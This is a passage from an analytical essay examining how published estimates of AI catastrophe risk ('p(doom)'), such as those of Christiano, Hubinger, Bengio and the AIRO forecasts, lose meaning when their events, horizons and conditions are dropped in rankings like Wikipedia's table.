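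This defence works only if people know what the number is a probability of. The blogger Scott Alexander gave much more detail in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written after somebody misread his views on AI. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then gives a 25 percent chance of it by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, with his reasons for earlier and later dates. Readers can dispute particular steps in his reasoning and, in a few years, check some of his predictions. Hubinger's single sentence gives them much less to dispute or check, though still more than the phrase "serious risks" does.

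Harford is more interested in what people use the figures for than in whether they are accurate. He writes that predictions can be small talk, or a way to get attention or build a reputation. He also tells a story about planners at a computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but not whether people would get it from laptops or from the mainframes the company sold. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still useless. He ends by asking whether trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

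There is some evidence that Hubinger's 10 percent figure started a public debate that September. Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg reports, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. They may have been reacting to Coxon, who gave no percentage, but according to Axios, Hubinger's support had made the warning far more explosive. Harford's story about the planners is harder to answer, because a bare 10 percent doesn't tell a government whether to guard against engineered viruses or against AI systems that improve themselves. Hubinger did say which he feared in his follow-up, but charts and headlines have no room for that detail.

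Bryan Cantrill, another software engineer, objects to the fear itself. Cantrill (2026) opens *The contagion of fear* by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends told a room full of humanities students working on term papers that a computer virus was spreading through the machines. The students screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. Gold summarises the lesson as how irresponsible it is for technologists to spread fear.

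But Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus. If there had been one, or if they had sincerely thought so, most people would say they were right to speak up. Hubinger and Coxon appear to believe what they wrote, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. The story fits better as a warning about losing control of a claim. The humanities students couldn't check what they had heard, and neither can most people who read about a 10 percent chance of extinction. Once Hubinger had posted his sentence, he couldn't control whether people repeated it with a time frame of ten years or four.

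## What happens to the ranking when definitions are restored

Wikipedia's table lists Paul Christiano at 50 percent. He heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI and ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2023 he wrote a blog post, "My views on 'doom'", largely because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. The post contains eight probabilities, and his place in a ranking depends on which one an editor picks.

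### Paul Christiano's figures

Three of the eight are totals. Christiano gave 22 percent to an AI takeover and 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave 46 percent to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. The other five are the parts that make up these totals. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that turns the estimates into diagrams, reproduces the breakdown:

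Takeover: 15 (by AI that people build) + 7 (by smarter AI that those systems build later) = 22

Most people die: 11 (because of a takeover) + 9 (for other reasons, such as a more destructive war) = 20

Irreversible mess: 22 (takeover) + 9 (deaths without a takeover) + 15 (anything else) = 46

Adding 22 and 20 would count deaths from a takeover twice, so the last line includes only the 9 points for deaths from other causes. "Anything else" includes people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. About a third of the 46 percent therefore comes from futures in which AI doesn't take over and most people survive.

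The table below shows where Christiano would rank among the 39 people on Wikipedia's list, depending on which of his figures is used, if the other 38 rows stayed the same. Ranges again count as their midpoints and inequalities as their limits. The table's last two rows are from 2026.

| Figure | Event | Horizon | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, rounded from 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Joint 11th |
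| 22% | AI takeover | Not stated | 18th |
| 20% | Most people die | Ten years after powerful AI | Joint 18th |
| 15% | Takeover by AI that people build | Not stated | Joint 21st |
| 11% | Most people die because of a takeover | Ten years after powerful AI | 24th |
| 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years from September 2026 | Joint 21st |
| 4% | Irreversible loss of control | One year from September 2026 | 33rd |

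He held all of the first five opinions on the same day. He also warned that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. That variation would move him only between 11th and 15th place, much less than the choice of event does.

Christiano added that only the 15 percent, for a takeover by AI that people build, had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to him even on that figure, and definitely not on the others. The 50 percent in the lists is therefore one of the figures he had least confidence in. He told a reader that the 15 percent would be more like 50 if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. Using that conditional estimate could return him to joint 11th, although it measures something completely different from the 50 percent in the lists.

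Others had thought Christiano's estimate was much lower. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten (2023) put him at 10–20 percent in a ranked list, below Eli Lifland at 35 percent. The 46 percent in Christiano's post a month later would have put him above Lifland. One reader of that post, whose own figure was 80–90 percent, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20 than to 50.

Wikipedia's row cites an article in The Independent, published six days after the post, with the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The headline doesn't define doom, and it calls Christiano ChatGPT's creator although he had left OpenAI the year before ChatGPT came out. Wikipedia's footnote is much better, because it explains the 50 percent and adds the figures for a takeover and for deaths. But it labels the figure for deaths "human extinction", and Christiano told a reader that he meant the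 death of more than half of all people.

### "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A footnote gives his all-things-considered estimate of 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. The statement specifies the event, the horizon, the date and the kind of judgment, which hardly any row in Wikipedia's table does.

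If the yearly risk stayed at 4 percent, it would come to 11.5 percent over three years (1 − 0.96³). His 15 percent implies about 6 percent in each of the two later years, so he expected the danger to grow. That growth also makes the 4 percent misleading in a ranking, where it would place him just below Casey Newton even though he called the risk acute in the same statement.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) and *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) both quote Christiano's words about irreversible loss of control. The first headline presents them as support for a warning about extinction. Christiano wrote that most people "could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence, but his percentages are for losing control.

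On a podcast in November, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked Christiano about the risk that AI takes over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". His estimate had probably gone up, though this may only be a looser way of saying 4 percent, which is closer to 10 than to 1 by ratio but not by difference. He said two developments in the previous two months had changed his view of how fast things could go. One was how well AI systems now did at mathematics and computer science research, and the other was evidence that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled.

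He also said the risk would be "significantly more" than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised the message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if "we press ahead as fast as we can". In his answer about the coming year, Christiano gave no figure beyond "significantly more" than 10 percent. If an editor used the summary to update Wikipedia's table, the row would still read 50 percent, and readers would think his view hadn't changed since 2023, even though the event, the horizon and the condition would all be different. On 29 November, nearly two weeks after the interview, the table still had the 2023 figure.

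### Karnofsky, Irving and Bengio

Holden Karnofsky's row gives 10–90 percent, which is the range of estimates he finds reasonable for one specific scenario. It comes from an August 2022 essay about a "nearcast", in which developers build transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10 percent or over 90. He was criticising overconfidence, and his own estimate could be 15 percent or 85. The midpoint of 50 puts him level with Christiano, but it is only the middle of that range. Astral Codex Ten also listed him at 50 percent, with the warning that it was for "a somewhat related question". Wikipedia's footnote now quotes the passage from the essay, but the column of figures still presents the range as his p(doom).

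Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, posted his 50 percent in October 2026. According to Wikipedia's footnote, the figure is conditional on someone creating superintelligence and reflects his personal uncertainty. He probably chose an even chance because he doesn't know, much as Hinton did for his higher figure. The footnote gives no event or deadline. If Irving sees no other danger and thinks superintelligence is 90 percent likely, his unconditional figure would be 45 percent, which would put him 15th in the table. If he thinks it is 30 percent likely, his figure would be 15 percent, level with Khan's.

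Christiano made a similar conditional judgment in his September statement, but without a number. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. To "expect" something normally means to think it more likely than not, so on the same day he gave 4 percent for the coming year and, in effect, more than 50 percent if that condition is met. Irving's 50 percent is more like the second figure, though Christiano's condition is stricter.

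Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent is lower than the product of the two inputs that the ABC published, 50 percent for human-level AI and more than 50 percent for a large-scale attack on humanity. But the ABC wrote that he used "several inputs, including" these two, so he probably multiplied by something else as well. Let *q* be his second input and *r* the combined effect of anything the ABC left out. Then:

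0.20 = 0.50 × q × r, so r = 0.40 / q

Since *q* is above 0.5, *r* must be below 0.8. For instance, if Bengio gave people an even chance of fending off the attack, *q* would have to be 0.8. We can't tell from the two published inputs what else he had in mind.

Bengio's 20 percent already includes a 50 percent chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within the decade. If all the danger he was counting comes from its arrival, his figure given human-level AI is 40 percent (0.20 / 0.50). That figure is fairer to compare with Irving's, which is also conditional. The table lists the two men 30 points apart, but the gap between their conditional figures is about 10 points. The conditions still differ, because Irving's is superintelligence, which is a good deal more than human-level AI.

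### Ten rows with their definitions

The next table does the same for ten people, in the order of Wikipedia's figures. Each row uses the statement Wikipedia's figure is based on, and "not stated" means that neither the speaker nor the interviewer supplied that part, as far as the published accounts show. Hinton's date is uncertain because *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) places his session at METR in April 2024, while Wikipedia gives 27 June, which may be the day METR published the video.

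| Person | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Statement date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 46%, listed as 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Not stated | 27 April 2023 | Blog post |
| Irving | 50% | Not stated | Not stated | Someone creates superintelligence | 15 October 2026 | Post on X |
| Karnofsky | 10–90%, not his own estimate | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build transformative AI very soon | 29 August 2022 | Essay |
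| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | None, since the chance of human-level AI is an input | July 2023 | ABC interview |
| Musk | 10–20%, listed as 10–30% | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Not stated | March 2024 | Abundance Summit |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Not stated | Not stated | 6 October 2023 | The Logan Bartlett Show |
| Hinton | 10–20% | "The existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated | April or June 2024 | METR session |
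| Khan | 15% | AI kills everyone | Not stated | Not stated | 10 November 2023 | Hard Fork |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | 8 September 2026 | Post on X |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | Not stated | March 2020 | *The Precipice* |

Half of the 30 cells for event, horizon and condition read "not stated", including seven horizons and seven conditions. The missing conditions matter less, because a speaker who mentions no condition often means the figure to be unconditional. Every figure needs a horizon, however, and when none is stated, a listener can't tell whether the speaker meant "ever" or "in my lifetime".

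Ten people make 45 pairs. Two people can be put in order despite their different definitions if one of them gives a higher figure for a narrower event over a shorter period. Suppose A's event is entirely included in B's. Then:

P_A(B's event) ≥ P_A(A's event) > P_B(B's event)

If A gives a higher probability for a narrower event than B gives for a broader one, A must think both events are more likely than B does. A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one, so A's probability for B's event must be at least as high as A's stated figure, which is already higher than B's. For the same reason, B's probability for A's event can't exceed B's stated figure, which is lower than A's.

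Hubinger and Ord come close to meeting this test. Hubinger puts the chance that all humans die by 2036 above 10 percent, while Ord gives 10 percent to a wider class of catastrophes by 2120. Ord counts only unaligned AI, which might exclude people using an obedient AI to kill everyone, but this probably makes little difference because Hubinger is also mainly worried about superintelligence. Hubinger is therefore more worried than Ord was in 2020, although they tie in a ranking by Wikipedia's figures.

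Four other pairs are similar enough for a rough comparison. Three are the pairings of Hinton, Khan and Musk, who all answered about extinction or something very close to it, without a deadline. The fourth is Amodei and Bengio, who in 2023 both answered about a large catastrophe. All four pairs are ties because the figures overlap, and Musk had said he was agreeing with Hinton. To compare any of the other 40 pairs, a reader would have to guess at least one missing definition or compare events as different as a takeover and everybody's death.

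Choosing a better statement would sometimes make the figures comparable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving "a 10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", which he called a reasonable number. This statement specifies both an event and a time horizon. Hubinger gives a higher probability for the same event in half the time, so the two could also be ranked.

Changing the definitions would affect the middle of Wikipedia's ranking more than its ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability that everyone dies above 95 percent, and that is about as narrow an event as anyone in the table uses. No plausible change of definition would lower his estimate to Khan's level or raise Marc Andreessen's zero very far. But 18 of the 39 people give estimates between 5 and 30 percent, where a different event or deadline can easily move someone past a dozen others.

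### Compilations that keep the event

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* contains 25 estimates from 15 people, some of whom have several rows. Unlike most lists, it has a column headed "What is Estimated?" Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has three estimates of the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60 to 70 percent without safety efforts, 30 to 40 percent with a typical amount of effort and 10 to 20 percent with the best efforts. A list with one row per person could accurately place him near the top or near the bottom, depending on which estimate it used. Another column marks a person's most recent best guess, to distinguish it from older and conditional figures.

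The table also contains a pair that can be compared properly. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the draft report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares both put numbers on its six premises for the period to 2070. The premises run from whether sufficiently advanced AI becomes feasible to whether its seizing power would amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's original calculation was:

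0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Soares's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 77 percent, so they average about 96 percent each (geometric mean), while Carlsmith's average 61 percent. Readers can compare the steps one at a time to see why the two men disagree. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10 percent, and the table includes both of his answers with their years.

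Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, added up the probabilities of scenarios instead of multiplying steps. His worked example puts existential risk from AI this century at about 25 percent. Human extinction accounts for only 1.2 percentage points. Another 7 points cover a future in which AI is broadly aligned with human values but people ruin it by abusing animals or digital minds. A chart that defined p(doom) as extinction and listed him at 25 percent would overstate his estimate of extinction risk about twentyfold.

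The table has careful columns, but it is out of date. AI Impacts call it an early draft that may contain errors, and nobody has edited it since December 2023. It gives 10 percent, from 2019, as Christiano's most recent estimate, although his "My views on 'doom'" came out seven months before the last edit. The event it lists for that 10 percent is how much worse the future is "in expectation" because people fail to align AI, which is an expected loss rather than a probability. The expected loss would be 10 percent if there were a one in ten chance of losing everything, and also if humanity were certain to lose a tenth of what it could have had.

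The definitions also take up room. Scott Aaronson gave 2 percent for an event defined in 28 words, in which the generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction. Wikipedia lists him at 5–50 percent, depending on the definition. The longer entry is far more useful to someone who wants to know what he thought, but it would be hard to fit on a chart or say on a podcast. The people in the table are also less famous. Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Khan are all missing, so a journalist looking for a familiar name would have little reason to quote it.

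The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford discussed, leaves out famous people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it three days after Hubinger's post. Four AI models forecast the chance that AI will be the proximate cause of an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, and the dashboard shows the median forecast. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research, gives a short reason and lists its main sources. The table compares the first results with those of the institute's panel of human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June.

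| Deadline | AI models, median | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the event stays the same and only the deadline changes. The models' probability for 2100 is about 26 times their probability for 2030. (Twelve days later, Harford reported a figure below 5 percent for 2050. The models run every week, so both numbers may have been right.) AIRO also reports a forecast conditional on AI capabilities progressing faster over the next six months than each model predicted. Under that condition, the probability for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67 percent.

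Changing the event while keeping the deadline fixed makes an even bigger difference. In the same survey of experts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is 31 times the 2 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, though a headline could call either event "a disaster caused by AI."

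Good definitions don't show that a forecast is accurate. By July 2026, an AI model had matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but that benchmark scores questions whose outcomes are known, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. The four models' forecasts for that year ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method produces such figures, and that objection applies equally to a figure with every column filled in. Arvind Narayanan, one of the paper's two writers, nevertheless advises the institute's expert panel and considers the panel extremely valuable.

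Even people who define their own questions carefully can misstate a famous person's answer. The post that introduced AIRO opens by saying that Amodei estimated a 25 percent chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades. His estimate was of the chance that things go "really, really badly," and he gave no deadline. The post then contrasts his figure with the experts' 0.3 and 2 percent, as though they had all answered the same question.

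### Averaging and ranking the original list

The mean of the 39 figures on Wikipedia is 34.5 percent and the median is 20 percent. Neither is the probability of a single event, because the table mixes answers to different questions, with different people answering each one. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, gave 0.0001 percent to extinction from AI by 2030, 0.38 percent to extinction by 2100 and 2.13 percent to an AI catastrophe by 2100. The average of these figures, 0.84 percent, is not their estimate for any of the three questions.

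There is no particular reason to expect the differences in definition to cancel out, the way random errors tend to in a large group. A broader event raises the figure, a shorter time horizon lowers it, and assuming superintelligence usually raises it. The average would be right only if these effects happened to balance among the 39 people editors chose. Nobody can correct for them either, because seven of the ten people in the rebuilt table gave no time horizon.

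An average makes more sense when everyone has answered the same question. Kauk reports that the answers of 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. The standard deviation of Wikipedia's list is about 33 points. The survey's spread comes from disagreement and from different readings of the same sentence. The list's spread also comes from differences in definitions and in how entries were selected, and it's impossible to tell how much of the extra spread each accounts for. The survey's median of 5 percent fairly describes what the researchers who replied thought, whether or not they were right.

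The median of Wikipedia's list shows what sort of number a reader is likely to see beside a well-known name, which is useful to someone studying public debate. A ranking can help a reader find the most and least worried people quickly, but it can't support a claim that Amodei is more worried than Khan, or that Bengio is less worried than Irving.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, contains a comparison that does support a claim of this kind. The researchers asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, gave 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. Because both groups had answered the same question, the researchers could treat the gap as a real disagreement and ask what would reduce it.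 The participants then worked together to find forecasting questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most.
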